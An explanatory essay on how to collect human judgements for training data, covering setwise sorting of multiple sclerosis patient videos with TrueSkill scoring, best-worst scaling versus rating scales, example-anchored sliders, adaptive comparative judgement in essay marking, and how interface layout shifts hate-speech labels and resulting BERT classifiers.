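The drawback of pairwise comparison was time. Fifty videos make 1,225 pairs, and each of the 11 neurologists took between 87 and 146 minutes to compare them. A collection of 300 videos, still small for training, makes 44,850 pairs. Sarkar and colleagues estimate that comparing these would take more than 37 hours, which allows about three seconds a pair. At the neurologists' pace, it would take 53 to 89 hours.

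### Eight videos on a touchscreen

For the third attempt, the team built SorTable, which shows a set of videos as thumbnails on a touchscreen. The neurologist drags them into order from least to most severe. Tapping a thumbnail enlarges that video in the centre, between its left and right neighbours, so the neurologist can check the order of the three and swap them if it's wrong. Each thumbnail starts with a bright blue circle that fades over the first three touches, to remind the neurologist not to skip a video.

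The neurologist puts videos of equal severity in a stack. This shortens the task, because the neurologist can compare the next video with only one video from the stack. The team tested early versions of the interface with three neurologists from the project over four weeks, and added a handle for moving a whole stack after the first session.

They also noticed that one neurologist liked to place a video by comparing it with several others. The screen enlarged only neighbouring videos, so the neurologist had to remember the distant ones or briefly move them next to each other. The team therefore added a two-finger gesture. The left finger holds one thumbnail while the right taps others, and the screen shows each tapped video alongside the first.

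### Turning sorted sets into scores

A neurologist who sorts several sets produces several short rankings, but the model needs one number per video on a single scale. SorTable gets these numbers from TrueSkill, a rating system for online games. Sarkar and colleagues chose it over the Bradley-Terry model because it suits a task with few annotators and many items, converges after fewer comparisons, and can handle ties and sets of more than two items.

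*TrueSkill*, by Herbrich, Minka and Graepel, represents each player's skill by a mean, μ, which is the current estimate, and a standard deviation, σ, which measures the uncertainty of that estimate. Here the player is a video and the skill is the severity of the patient's symptoms. The method assumes that a video's apparent severity varies around the true value with standard deviation β each time someone looks, and that the neurologist ranks the video with the higher apparent severity as more severe.

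Every video starts with a mean of 25 and a standard deviation of 25/3, or about 8.33. The usual value of β is 25/6, or about 4.17. Suppose the neurologist judges video A to be more severe than video B, with ties not allowed. The total uncertainty about the difference in apparent severity is

$$c = \sqrt{2\beta^2 + \sigma_A^2 + \sigma_B^2} \approx 13.18$$

The means then move apart:

$$\mu_A' = \mu_A + \frac{\sigma_A^2}{c}\,v \qquad \mu_B' = \mu_B - \frac{\sigma_B^2}{c}\,v$$

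$$v = \frac{\phi(t)}{\Phi(t)} \qquad t = \frac{\mu_A - \mu_B}{c}$$

Here $\phi(t)$ is the height of the standard bell curve at $t$, and $\Phi(t)$ is the area under the curve to the left of $t$. The two videos start level, so $t$ is 0 and $v$ is 0.399/0.5, or about 0.80. Each mean moves by 69.4/13.18 × 0.80, or about 4.2, which puts A at 29.2 and B at 20.8. The uncertainty also shrinks:

$$\sigma_A'^2 = \sigma_A^2\left(1 - \frac{\sigma_A^2}{c^2}\,v(v + t)\right)$$

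For both videos, σ falls from 8.33 to about 7.2.

TrueSkill moves the means further when a result is more surprising. It now gives A a 76% chance of coming out ahead if the neurologist compares the same pair again. That result would raise A's mean by only 1.8. If B came out ahead instead, A's mean would fall by 5.7 to 23.5 and B's would rise by the same amount to 26.5, ranking B above A.

Stacking two videos, which counts as a tie, also reduces the uncertainty about both. The default settings of a Python package, also named *TrueSkill*, assume that one result in ten is a tie. With these settings, a tie between two new items leaves both means at 25 but lowers each σ to about 6.5, while a win lowers it only to about 7.2.

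SorTable treats a sorted set as a game with eight players. The algorithm applies the two-player update to neighbours in the ranking, first against second, second against third and so on, and repeats this until the numbers stop changing much. In Microsoft Research's example with eight new players, the winner's mean rises to 36.8, the loser's falls to 13.2, and the fourth and fifth players end at 26.3 and 23.7. Uncertainty falls most for the players in the middle, to about 4.9, because they have others close above and below them. It stays higher for the winner, at 5.7, because the winner might be only slightly better than the rest or far better.

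The resulting scores have no clinical meaning of their own, because a collection of very mild cases would get the same range of scores as a collection of severe ones. According to Sarkar and colleagues, people therefore also label a few of the videos, and the algorithm infers labels for the rest. The method still depends on those few labels, and an error in one could affect many videos with nearby scores.

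### Choosing the sets

Some videos have to appear in more than one set so that the separate rankings can be joined. Suppose a neurologist sorts videos A to H and ranks H as the most severe. The next set contains F, G and H again with five new videos, I to M, and the neurologist ranks all five as more severe than H. TrueSkill can then infer that I to M are more severe than A to E, although the neurologist never saw those two groups together.

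A larger overlap between sets connects them more firmly but leaves less room for new videos. If each set of eight after the first repeats $k$ videos from earlier sets, covering $n$ videos takes about $1 + (n - 8)/(8 - k)$ sets. For 400 videos, an overlap of three requires 80 sets and an overlap of six requires 197.

The team chose the set size partly by trial. The three project neurologists thought seven videos ideal. They found five too easy, especially when several had the same label, and ten very tiring. The team also used the pairwise answers for the earlier 50 videos to simulate different set sizes and overlaps, and measured how well the resulting scores matched the ranking from all 11 neurologists. The team settled on sets of eight videos with an overlap of three.

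The team also chose to build sets from patients of varied rather than similar severity. The neurologists found varied sets less tiring and finished them faster, and in the simulations varied sets matched the earlier ranking better. Similar patients would have allowed more stacks and given TrueSkill harder distinctions to learn from. Building varied sets requires a rough estimate of each patient's severity, which came from a clinician's ordinary rating. At 3.3 seconds a video, rating 40 videos takes about two minutes, and an occasional wrong score only makes a set slightly less varied.

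### The experiment

Eight neurologists from outside the project compared the same 40 videos of the Finger Nose Test by both methods. They used SorTable for both, with two videos on screen for pairwise comparison and eight for setwise. The order of the methods varied between neurologists, and each waited at least three days before using the second method so that they would be less likely to remember patients. They all worked at one hospital because the videos couldn't leave it.

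| | Pairwise | Setwise |
|---|---:|---:|
| Global ICC | 0.70 | 0.83 |
| Mean correlation between two neurologists | 0.77 | 0.85 |
| Mean total time | 77.9 minutes | 23.8 minutes |
| Sets sorted by each neurologist | 858 | 10 |
| Median time per set | 4.2 seconds | 127.8 seconds |

Sarkar and colleagues expected sorting in sets to be faster but slightly less consistent, and were surprised to find it both faster and more consistent. Both differences were statistically significant, but the test for consistency made significance too easy to reach. It treated the correlations between the 28 possible pairs of eight people as independent, although each person appears in seven pairs, so one unusually erratic neurologist could lower seven correlations at once.

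Afterwards, the neurologists completed the NASA Task Load Index, a questionnaire about mental and physical demand, time pressure, performance, effort and frustration. The scores didn't differ significantly between the two versions. With only eight people, a moderate difference could easily go undetected, and the University of Cambridge lecture calls the result inconclusive. The neurologists complained that the videos were too small in both versions.

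They used stacks in 74 of the 80 sets. Stacks usually held two videos, though at least one held six. Five people used the two-finger comparison. Some watched most of the videos first and then moved each one about once, often placing the clearest extremes before the middle. This resembles insertion sort, which puts each item into its place in turn. Others kept swapping neighbours until every video was in place, as in bubble sort. Each person made between 153 and 323 actions over the ten sets, but two people who took equally long made 171 and 323. Strategy had no clear connection with experience, speed or consistency, so there was no obvious reason to make everyone sort in the same way.

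### Where the time went

Sarkar and colleagues didn't check their efficiency claim by calculating relations per minute, but their published figures make this possible. Sorting a set of eight videos gives 28 pairwise relations, counting ties, so ten sets give 280. The neurologists therefore produced 11.8 relations per minute with sets and 11.0 with pairs. At their pairwise rate, 280 pairs would have taken about 25 minutes, only a minute or two longer than the ten sets. Nearly all of the 54-minute saving came from asking the neurologists for fewer relations.

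The pairwise task covered every possible pair of videos. Forty videos make 780 pairs, but each neurologist judged 858, and the paper doesn't explain the difference. The extra 78 are exactly a tenth of 780, which would fit a design that repeated 10% of the pairs to check whether neurologists agreed with themselves. TrueSkill doesn't need every pair, so the experiment compared a set design that saves labelling effort with the pairwise design that takes the most.

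Comparing videos in pairs might have been as quick as sorting them in sets if the experiment had used fewer pairs. Microsoft Research estimates that TrueSkill needs at least 12 two-player games per player, or three eight-player games, to find a player's level. For 40 videos, that is 240 pairs or 15 sets, which would take 22 and 36 minutes respectively at the neurologists' pace. In the experiment, each video appeared on average in about 43 pairs but only two sets. The minimums assume well-matched players, and the real number can be up to three times higher. They therefore don't establish that pairs are faster, but they show that the result depends heavily on the number of pairs in the baseline.

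The project had apparently already tried a sparse design. *Automation of clinical assessments via machine learning and paired comparisons*, an abstract on MS videos of the same exercise, describes using a variant of TrueSkill to show neurologists only the most informative pairs. A fairer test of SorTable would compare its ten sets with about 280 selected pairs, using the same algorithm for both. If the sets still gave better results, the improvement would be due to the interface.

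The same caution applies to larger collections. Sarkar and colleagues estimate that 400 videos would take about 100 hours with pairs and 3.5 hours with sets. The second figure assumes 100 sets at the median time, so each video would still appear only twice. A sparse pairwise design that also kept the number of comparisons per video constant would need 2,800 pairs, which would take 3.3 hours at the median of 4.2 seconds each. With either method, the work grows in proportion to the number of videos, but the ranking may become less exact. Herbrich and colleagues put the information needed to rank $n$ items at about $n$ log $n$, so a complete ranking needs more comparisons per video as the collection grows.

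### Why fewer judgements agreed better

The higher agreement is harder to explain than the time saved, because the neurologists gave about a third as many judgements, and more judgements should normally average out more mistakes. The University of Cambridge lecture offers three possible explanations.

Fatigue is a plausible explanation, since the pairwise task took more than an hour and repeated the same small decision 858 times. It would be easy to test by scoring only the first 280 pairs each neurologist judged and seeing whether agreement improves. The lecture's second suggestion, that TrueSkill allows for noise, can't explain the difference by itself if TrueSkill produced the scores in both conditions. The third is that a set gives the neurologist more reference points. Someone unsure about two patients can look at six others before deciding, and may notice that a tremor which seemed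 severe next to a healthy patient is fairly mild.

The choice of sets may also have raised agreement, a possibility that Sarkar and colleagues don't discuss. They state that all the neurologists compared the same videos, but not whether everyone received the same ten sets. Suppose everyone did, and one set put a moderate case among seven mild ones. Every neurologist would place it at the top, and its mean after that set would be about 36.8. If the other seven cases were severe, its mean would be about 13.2. Its second set would correct some of the error, but each video appeared only twice, so some would probably remain. The neurologists' scores would then share an error caused by the set, and the ICC would count it as a real difference between patients.

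Varied sets limit this problem because each set covers a wide range of severity. But they may also raise agreement by including fewer pairs of nearly equal patients, which people are most likely to disagree about. The exhaustive task included every such pair. To separate these effects from a real improvement in judgement, researchers could divide the same videos into sets differently for half the neurologists. If agreement was lower between the two halves than within them, part of the agreement within each half came from sharing the same sets.

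*Setwise comparison* (2019), a medical paper evidently on the same experiment, checks the validity of the scores against two outside measures. These are the tremor score from Neurostatus, a standardised version of the clinical examination, and the Nine-Hole Peg Test, which times patients as they put pegs into holes and remove them. Correlation with the clinical score was 0.86 for both methods, and with the peg test it was 0.64 for sets and 0.66 for pairs.

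So the setwise scores appear about as valid as the pairwise ones, with no sign that they are more valid. If the correlations were calculated from individual neurologists' scores, a rise in reliability from 0.70 to 0.83 should have raised the peg-test correlation from 0.66 to about 0.72, assuming the extra reliability was real. If they were calculated from scores averaged over eight people, both methods would already be so reliable that the correlation should rise by less than 0.01. Either rise would be hard to detect with 40 videos.

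### The missing test of the model

The University of Cambridge lecture also states that the team's new way of collecting labels overcame noise and improved the algorithm's accuracy by 10%. It cites no source for the figure and doesn't explain whether 10% means percentage points or which labels were the baseline.

The project's own papers don't supply the missing details. Sarkar and colleagues report no trained model, and the medical paper *Setwise comparison* reports only the ratings. *Automation of clinical assessments* reports "robust prediction performance" for EDSS scores, but it doesn't report any improvement from changing the labels, and its neurologists compared videos in pairs rather than sets. Until a study reports the models, the labels and the test data, the 10% figure is weak evidence that sorting videos in sets produces a better model.

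If the team tested the old model against the old labels and the new model against the new ones, accuracy could rise simply because the new test labels contained fewer errors. To compare the models fairly, the team would need to test both on the same test set, and ideally against an outside measure such as the peg test as well.

### Informative sets and easy sets

SorTable's varied sets go against a common strategy in active learning, where an algorithm chooses which examples people should label. That strategy is to choose the examples whose labels the model predicts with the least confidence. TrueSkill's matchmaking has a similar effect because it pairs players who are likely to draw. Herbrich and colleagues point out that these games are the most informative, since their results are the hardest to predict.

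Bits measure how much information a comparison of two videos provides. When both videos are equally likely to be the more severe, a reliable answer gives one bit. When one video already has a 95% chance of being more severe, a reliable answer gives only 0.29 bits on average. But annotators are less reliable on close pairs. If they get a close pair right only 60% of the time, their answer gives about 0.03 bits, a tenth as much as a reliable answer about the 95% pair.

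According to the lecture, the ASSESS MS team found that choosing videos for the greatest information gain was a poor strategy with human labellers, because it gave them similar videos that were tiring to tell apart. The direct evidence is thin because it comes from usability sessions with only three neurologists. The simulations also support the finding, but they reused existing answers and couldn't measure fatigue.

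Liang and Grauman (2014), in *Beyond Comparing Image Pairs*, tried to find sets of images that were hard for their model to rank but easy for people. The model learned to rank images by visible properties, such as how much a person is smiling. It placed all the unlabelled images on a line according to its current estimates and searched for a group that lay close together, because their order was least certain. The images in a set also had to look different overall, so the researchers grouped the images beforehand by colour and general layout. When a candidate set wasn't varied enough, the program replaced an image with the next nearest one on the line.

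Crowd workers ticked the images that showed the most of the property, rather than dragging images into order, and repeated this with the remaining images until none were left. Images ticked together counted as equal, much like a stack in SorTable. In best-worst scaling, annotators pick only the items with the most and the least of the property in each set.

Liang and Grauman tested the learned ranking on separate images and found that their method needed 39% fewer rounds of labelling on average than passive selection, in which the model does not influence what people label. They did not measure the work in minutes, and the saving in time would disappear if a chosen set took 64% longer to sort than an ordinary one. Some of their experiments also reused labels that people had given earlier, so nobody had to sort the difficult sets.

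The two findings are compatible because they concern different kinds of variety. SorTable's sets varied in severity, the property the neurologists were judging, whereas Liang and Grauman's sets varied in general appearance but had similar model estimates of the property being judged. Early in training, those estimates are poor, so images that the model can't separate may be easy for a person to order. As the model improves, images with similar estimates should increasingly be hard for people to order too. Two patients with almost the same tremor are hard to order even if they differ in height and sit in different rooms.

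## Judging texts by rating, best-worst choice and pairwise comparison

The positivity of a word and the quality of an essay, like the severity of a tremor, have no natural unit, but researchers who want to measure them usually ask annotators for a number. If one annotator rates the word "good" 7 on a nine-point scale and another rates it 8, there is no way to tell from the word which is right. Words are much easier to study than patient videos because crowd workers can judge them, so researchers can collect tens of thousands of answers in two formats and compare the results.

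### What goes wrong with a rating scale

*Best-Worst Scaling More Reliable than Rating Scales* (Kiritchenko and Mohammad, 2017) lists four faults of rating scales. Different annotators give the same item different scores, and the same annotator may score it differently on different days. Annotators also favour a region of the scale, often the middle. Finally, a coarse scale doesn't let annotators place an item between two points, while a fine one can overwhelm them and make them less consistent.

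Annotators can use the same rating scale very differently. In *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026), which compared two ways of labelling aesthetic quality, annotators' average scores ranged from 2.30 to 3.65 on a five-point scale. One annotator gave a 1 or a 5 to 10% of items, while another did so for 81%. Researchers can correct for a generous annotator by subtracting that person's average from each of their scores, but no correction can recover the order of items that all received a 5.

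Correction also assumes that an annotator's habits stay the same. Kiritchenko and Mohammad had crowd workers rate 180 words and phrases twice, a few minutes to a few days apart. The second rating differed from the first 37% of the time, by an average of 1.27 points on a scale from −4 to 4, and changes were more common after longer intervals. Workers could have forgotten their first ratings, or they could have come to read the scale differently. *You are an expert annotator* (2024) points out that people may reinterpret a range of values as they see more examples.

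### The best and the worst of four

In best-worst scaling, which Jordan Louviere developed in 1991, the annotator sees a few items at a time, usually four, and picks the highest and the lowest on some property. *WASSA-2017 Shared Task on Emotion Intensity* (2017) gives the example of items A, B, C and D, with A the best and D the worst. These two choices establish that A beats the other three and that B and C beat D, which settles five of the six pairs and leaves only the order of B and C unknown.

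The usual way to score an item is to count:

$$\text{score} = \frac{\text{times best} - \text{times worst}}{\text{times shown}}$$

Suppose an annotator judges how positive five words are. The words make five different sets of four, each leaving out one word, so every word appears in four sets.

| Word | Times best | Times worst | Score |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| excellent | 4 | 0 | 1.00 |
| good | 1 | 0 | 0.25 |
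| okay | 0 | 0 | 0.00 |
| poor | 0 | 1 | −0.25 |
| awful | 0 | 4 | −1.00 |

"Good" is the best word only in the set without "excellent". The words end up in the right order, but the distances between them partly reflect which words shared a set. The gap between "excellent" and "good" is three times the gap between "good" and "okay", although the annotator never judged the size of either gap.

For a larger collection, best-worst choice needs only a small share of the possible sets. Kiritchenko and Mohammad used 6,414 sets for 3,207 terms, two per term, whereas comparing every pair would have taken more than five million judgements.

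### The test on 3,207 terms

The terms were 1,621 single words and 1,586 short phrases, such as a word with "not", "might" or "very" in front of it. Twenty workers scored each term on the rating scale, and ten workers judged each set of four terms in best-worst scaling. Each format used about 64,000 answers.

To measure consistency, Kiritchenko and Mohammad randomly split the answers in each format into two halves, calculated scores from each half and correlated them. They repeated this 100 times. The average correlation, called split-half reliability, was 0.98 for best-worst scaling and 0.95 for ratings. Best-worst scaling had the largest advantage when there were about five answers per term or fewer. It reached 0.95 with three answers per term in each half, while ratings needed ten.

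The advantage was also large for complicated phrases. Reliability was 0.96 against 0.80 for phrases with a modal verb such as "might", and 0.79 against 0.17 for 83 positive phrases containing a negation, such as "nothing wrong".

The same number of answers doesn't take the same amount of work with both methods, because a worker has to read four terms and make two choices for each best-worst answer. Kiritchenko and Mohammad didn't try to compare the effort. By their figures, best-worst scaling reaches a reliability of 0.95 in less time than rating only if judging a set of four terms takes less than about 3.3 times as long as giving one rating.

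The way the answers were split also favours best-worst scaling. Ten workers judged each set of terms, and their answers were divided between the two halves, so both halves contained the same sets. Errors caused by the makeup of a set would appear in both halves and count as consistency, as could have happened with the patient videos. Suppose all workers ordered the terms identically and each term appeared in eight random sets. Two halves with the same sets would correlate perfectly, but scores from two separate draws of sets would correlate at about 0.90. Real workers disagree on close calls, so the effect in the actual data may be a different size.

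This error matters most among terms of similar strength, where the real differences are small. The 83 negated phrases may be such a group. Their best-worst scores had almost no correlation with their ratings, partly because the ratings were so unreliable, but the figure of 0.79 doesn't establish that best-worst scaling measured their sentiment well. Across all the terms, the two formats correlated at 0.93. Kiritchenko and Mohammad acknowledge that neither format can serve as the truth for the other.

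The shared sets also affect how best to spend a labelling budget. Kiritchenko and Mohammad found similar reliability with one, one and a half or two sets per term when the total number of answers was the same. They concluded that a researcher can add either sets or workers. Adding sets seems safer, because extra workers can't correct an error caused by the makeup of a set.

More recent studies find smaller differences between rating and pairwise comparison. In *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor*, individual annotators' rankings correlated with the group's at 0.78 to 0.92 when they compared pairs and at 0.71 to 0.87 when they gave ratings. Personal habits still affected comparisons. Some annotators never declared a tie, while others did so for up to 26% of pairs, and those who declared more ties agreed less with the group.

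*Modeling Image-Caption Rating from Comparative Judgments* (2026) found that eight participants compared captions slightly faster than they rated them, and agreed with one another more when comparing. A rating took about ten seconds, much of it spent reading. Since every format requires reading, there is a limit to how much time a change of format can save. The limit is more serious for essays, because a comparison requires reading two of them.

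### A scale with examples on it

If annotators disagree because they interpret a scale differently, a designer can keep the scale and show what its points mean. *Goldilocks* (Chen, Weld and Zhang, 2021) does this with examples that people have already placed on the scale. An annotator judging the toxicity of an online comment sees five to seven other comments spread along a slider. As the annotator moves the handle, the screen also shows the nearest placed comments on either side, so choosing a position involves comparing comments.

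The annotator sets two limits for each new comment on a scale of examples ordered by toxicity. They move the left handle up from the bottom until it reaches an example that isn't clearly less toxic than the comment, then move the right handle down from the top until it reaches one that isn't clearly more toxic. They can't distinguish the comment's toxicity from that of the examples between the handles. The comment then joins the scale as another example.

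The range distinguishes disagreement from doubt. Suppose one annotator marks a range of 0.2 to 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1, and another marks 0.6 to 0.7. They disagree, and both are fairly sure. If both mark 0.2 to 0.7 instead, they agree that the comment is hard to place. If they could give only single ratings, they might choose 0.25 and 0.65 in both cases.

Chen and colleagues tested the parts of this design separately on crowd workers, who judged the toxicity of comments, how filling a pictured meal looked and the age of people in photographs. In the first experiment, workers marked a single position on a scale that had either written labels or seven examples. Disagreement, measured as the standard error across ten workers, was 13% lower with examples than with written labels for toxicity and for food, but 61% higher for age.

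The result for age makes sense because the written labels were numbers of years, which everybody understands in the same way. Workers who saw only photographs also had to guess the ages of the people pictured on the scale. Chen and colleagues therefore included both written labels and examples in the full design. Lower disagreement doesn't make the toxicity labels more valid, because a misplaced example could shift everyone's answers in the same direction.

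Chen and colleagues' second experiment tested whether people become more consistent when their own earlier placements appear on the scale. Workers placed the same item first, tenth and last in a series of 20, and showing them their earlier placements had no significant effect overall. In the 30% of sessions with the largest initial changes, consistency improved more when workers could see their earlier placements for toxicity and food, but not for age. There were only 12 to 15 of these sessions per group, too few to rule out chance.

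In the third experiment, Chen and colleagues used the ranges to predict how often other workers would judge one item to be higher than, lower than or indistinguishable from another. The ranges did somewhat better than single ratings. For toxicity, their predictions had an average distance of 0.33 from the true shares of answers, compared with 0.37 for single ratings. For food, the distances were 0.42 and 0.45. A distance of 0 would be a perfect match.

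The median worker took 593 seconds to give ranges for ten comments, including training, compared with 238 seconds for ordinary ratings and 502 for comparing all 45 pairs. Goldilocks was 20% faster for comments, and 48% faster for food, than collecting both ratings and pairwise comparisons, but this saves time only for someone who needs both. None of the three experiments trained a model, so they don't show whether the extra information would improve one.

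### From Thurstone's law to school essays

Comparison as a way of measuring is much older than crowd work. In 1927, the psychologist Louis Thurstone published his law of comparative judgement, which relates the distance between two things on a hidden scale to how often people prefer one to the other. He assumed that the apparent quality of a thing varies from one look to the next around a stable value. In the simplest version, this variation has the same standard deviation σ for everything and is independent between items:

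$$P(A \text{ over } B) = \Phi\left(\frac{a - b}{\sigma\sqrt{2}}\right)$$

As in TrueSkill, Φ is the area under the bell curve to the left of a value. An essay that is one σ better than another wins 76% of comparisons, and one that is two σ better wins 92%. The same relationship can be used in reverse to estimate how far apart two essays are from the share of comparisons each one wins. The Bradley-Terry model does the same with a slightly different curve.

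In the late 1990s, Alastair Pollitt of Cambridge Assessment, an English examinations body, looked into using comparison to reduce bias in marking. *Examining the reliability of Adaptive Comparative Judgement (ACJ) as an assessment tool* (Kimbell, 2021) describes how the method developed from there. Pollitt's main argument was that judges' strictness cancels out because it lowers their opinion of both essays equally. Differences in taste remain, so a judge who cares most about spelling and one who cares most about ideas may disagree about which essay is better.

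To reduce the number of comparisons, Pollitt and a team at Goldsmiths, University of London, developed adaptive comparative judgement, in which software uses earlier results to choose the next pair. The first four rounds worked like a Swiss chess tournament, pairing pieces of work with similar records of wins and losses. After that, the software estimated the quality of every piece and chose pairs in which the one with the higher estimate had odds of about two to one of winning.

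This favours close pairs, as TrueSkill's matchmaking does, because they provide more information. A common measure of that information is *p*(1 − *p*), where *p* is the chance that the first piece wins. The measure is 0.25 for an even match and still 0.22 when the odds are two to one.

In the Goldsmiths trial, 28 judges compared 357 portfolios of pupils' design work. They made 3,416 judgements, less than 6% of the possible pairs, and Pollitt reported a reliability of 0.95. Whitehouse and Pollitt (2012), in *Using adaptive comparative judgement to obtain a highly reliable rank order*, reported a reliability of 0.97 for 23 judges comparing 564 geography essays.

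These figures depend on many people judging each piece, whereas in England a single examiner usually marks an examination essay. Each portfolio in the Goldsmiths trial appeared in about 19 comparisons. Walland and Benton (2026), in *Multiple marking methods as alternatives to single marker analytical essay marking*, suggest that comparative methods may succeed because they use several markers and rely on an overall impression of the essay. They therefore designed a simpler rating format in which examiners choose a level for each skill but no exact mark within it, which should free time for more examiners to read each essay. A study would have to give comparison and rating the same marking time to find out whether comparison itself helps.

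### High reliability from random answers

The reported reliabilities had a more serious problem. Comparative judgement studies use a statistic called scale separation reliability, which estimates how much of the variation in scores is real:

$$\text{reliability} = 1 - \frac{\text{average squared error of the scores}}{\text{variance of the scores}}$$

In the Goldsmiths trial, the standard deviation of the scores was about 4.45 times their typical error, so reliability was 1 − 1/4.45², or 0.95.

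Bramley and Wheadon (2015), in *The reliability of Adaptive Comparative Judgment*, showed by simulation that adaptive pairing can substantially inflate the reliability statistic. Random data, with a true reliability of zero, could produce values above 0.8.

If judges compared 160 equally good essays by tossing a coin, about ten essays would win all of the first four tournament rounds and about ten would lose them all. With random pairing, a lucky essay would then meet ordinary ones and lose half its comparisons, so its score would fall towards the middle. With adaptive pairing, it would mostly meet other lucky essays. It would still lose half its comparisons, but that is expected against high-scoring opponents, so its score would stay high. The scores would remain spread out while each new judgement reduced their estimated error, so the formula would give a high reliability.

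Real judges don't choose at random as the simulated ones did, so the simulation can't show how far any reported reliability was wrong. A direct check is to have two teams judge the same work separately. Kimbell reports that in two studies of mathematics, the teams' rankings correlated at 0.86 and 0.87, close to the reported reliability of about 0.9. But in a study of International Baccalaureate essays, the rankings correlated at only 0.64, although the reported reliability was 0.95.

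The company that ran the software looked for the cause, and Rangel-Smith and Lynch published a remedy in 2018, which Kimbell describes. In their simulations, inflation was worst in the early rounds and when judges struggled to tell the work apart. They recommended pairing essays at least 1.5 to 2.5 logits apart. A logit is the log-odds unit of the Bradley-Terry model, and at a gap of 1.5 logits the better essay wins 82% of the time. They also advised against trusting the statistic before round 15 with a 1.5-logit gap, or before round 12 with a 2.5-logit gap.

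Bramley told Kimbell in 2020 that he thought the gap of 1.5 was sensible and agreed that 15 rounds would remove the inflation. He still asked whether adaptive pairing was worth the trouble, since random pairing gives a trustworthy figure and its only drawback is that it is slower.

The size of the slowdown depends on how widely the work varies in quality. Bramley thought a standard deviation of 1.9 logits realistic. With that spread, a random pair gives on average about 50% of the greatest possible information, measured by *p*(1 − *p*). A pair 1.5 logits apart gives 60% and a pair 2.5 apart gives 28%, so the remedy removes most of the advantage of choosing pairs at the smaller distance and reverses it at the larger. With a wider spread, most random pairs are one-sided and adaptive pairing saves more. Rangel-Smith and Lynch found that adaptive pairing could save ten rounds when judges discriminated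 well.

*Parameter estimation methods in Comparative Judgement* (2024) argues that adaptive pairing is more efficient, although No More Marking, the largest comparative judgement platform, has stopped investigating its own version. The paper links inflated reliability to biased estimates of quality, so better estimation might fix the inflation without making the pairs less informative.

### Scores without a fixed zero

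Comparison works better than rating when people lack a shared scale and only the order of the items matters, especially if each item will get few judgements. Rating suits properties with a familiar unit, such as age in years. It also suits decisions that need a threshold, such as whether a comment is toxic enough to remove, because comparisons alone can't set one.

Best-worst scores only show how an item compares with the others. Every set adds one "best" and one "worst", so the average score is always zero if all items appear equally often. If the five words in the earlier example had been "superb", "excellent", "good", "nice" and "fine", the same pattern of choices would have given "fine" a score of −1, the same as "awful" received. Anyone who read zero as neutral would conclude that "fine" was strongly negative. Similarly, if every pupil's essays improved equally, the comparisons and scores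 would stay the same, and an examination board couldn't tell from them whether more pupils should pass. In the Goldsmiths trial, the grades came from a separate process.

Best-worst scores are still relative after they are converted to a rating scale. *Sycophantic Praise* (2026), a study of excessive praise by language models, collected 718 best-worst judgements of four sentences each and converted the scores to a scale from 1 to 7, which allowed a comparison with language models' ratings on the same scale. But a converted score of 4 only describes a sentence's position among the sampled sentences, and a person or a language model might not rate its praise as moderate.

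Setting a threshold requires items whose absolute level somebody has judged, like the few labelled videos in the multiple sclerosis project. *Selecting the Best Few with Human Evaluators* (2026) shows how combining such ratings with pairwise comparisons can get more information from each rating. With ratings alone, a rating of item B changes only the estimate for B, but if comparisons have linked B to A, C and D, the same rating can change their estimates too.

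## Screen layout and question wording in content moderation

A platform has to decide whether each post stays up, which requires a threshold that comparisons between posts can't supply alone. Annotators therefore usually answer a yes-or-no question, such as whether a post is hate speech or breaks a rule. Two teams collected labels for the same items using different screens or questions, then trained models on each set of labels. The studies of grouped web pages and sorted patient videos did not report training models on different sets of labels in this way.

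### Five layouts for the same tweets

For *Annotation Sensitivity*, Kern, Eckman and colleagues (2023) selected 3,000 English-language tweets from 25,000 that other researchers had already labelled, using the old labels only to choose a mix of clear and disputed tweets. In late 2022 they recruited 917 people in the United States through Prolific, a platform for paid online studies, and randomly assigned each to one of five versions of the interface. Each person labelled up to 50 tweets, and each tweet was labelled by three people in each version.

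All annotators first read the same tutorial, which defined hate speech as language that expresses hatred towards a targeted group or is meant to demean its members. It defined offensive language as language that falls short of hate speech but that certain people or groups would find highly offensive. A tweet could contain both. The versions differed only in how they split and ordered the two questions.

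| Version | What the annotator did | Offensive | Hate speech |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| One screen | Ticked hate speech, offensive language, both or neither | 51.6% | 26.8% |
| Two screens, hate first | Answered about hate, then offence, for each tweet | 58.8% | 29.6% |
| Two screens, offence first | Answered about offence, then hate, for each tweet | 58.5% | 28.2% |
| Two rounds, hate first | Answered about hate for all tweets, then offence for all | 54.4% | 33.5% |
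| Two rounds, offence first | Answered about offence for all tweets, then hate for all | 59.0% | 31.8% |

The one-screen version produced the fewest positive labels of both kinds. Switching from one screen to two rounds, with offence labelled first, would add about 740 offensive labels per 10,000 similar tweets. The sample contains more disputed tweets than an ordinary feed, so the effect on a platform's full traffic could be smaller.

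Random assignment makes it very likely that the layouts caused the larger differences, but the smaller ones are less certain. Kern and colleagues report a highly significant gap of only 1.4 percentage points in hate speech labels between the two versions with two screens per tweet (*t* = 5.93). A simple test on the published shares gives a *t* of about 2.1, even treating every label as independent. Matching the tweets across versions would raise that figure, but accounting for strict and lenient annotators would lower it, since each annotator gave about 49 labels.

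Kern and colleagues suggest two reasons for the low counts when both categories appeared on one screen, but their data can't separate them. Annotators may have ticked one box that seemed good enough and moved on, which survey researchers call satisficing. Or seeing the categories side by side may have made them focus on the difference and choose between them. The tutorial could have encouraged this by defining offensive language as falling short of hate speech. Choosing between the categories would explain the missing "offensive" ticks on hateful tweets, but not why hate speech labels were also at their lowest. The team acknowledges that it should have included a sixth version with the boxes in reverse order.

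An earlier experiment by four of the same researchers, published in 2022, found a different pattern. Kern and colleagues report that annotators using one screen labelled 41.3% of tweets as hate speech and 40.0% as offensive. With two screens, the shares were 46.6% and 35.4% when hate speech came first, and 39.3% and 33.8% when offensive language came first. One screen therefore gave the highest share of offensive labels in 2022 but the lowest in 2023. Layout affected the labels in both experiments, but a designer couldn't use the results of one to correct for the layout in the other.

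### From shifted labels to trained models

Kern and colleagues set aside 750 tweets for testing and trained a separate model on each version's labels for the other 2,250. The models were copies of BERT, a language model that researchers often adapt for classifying text. They kept all three labels for each tweet instead of taking a majority vote, so a tweet with two yes labels and one no label trains the model towards a probability of two thirds.

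A small shift in the labels can flip some predictions and leave others unchanged. Suppose that 47% of annotators would call a tweet offensive when the labelling task is on one screen, and 54% when it is split across two. A model that learned those shares perfectly and flagged anything above 50% would pass the tweet in the first case and flag it in the second. A tweet that moved from 87% to 94% would be flagged both times.

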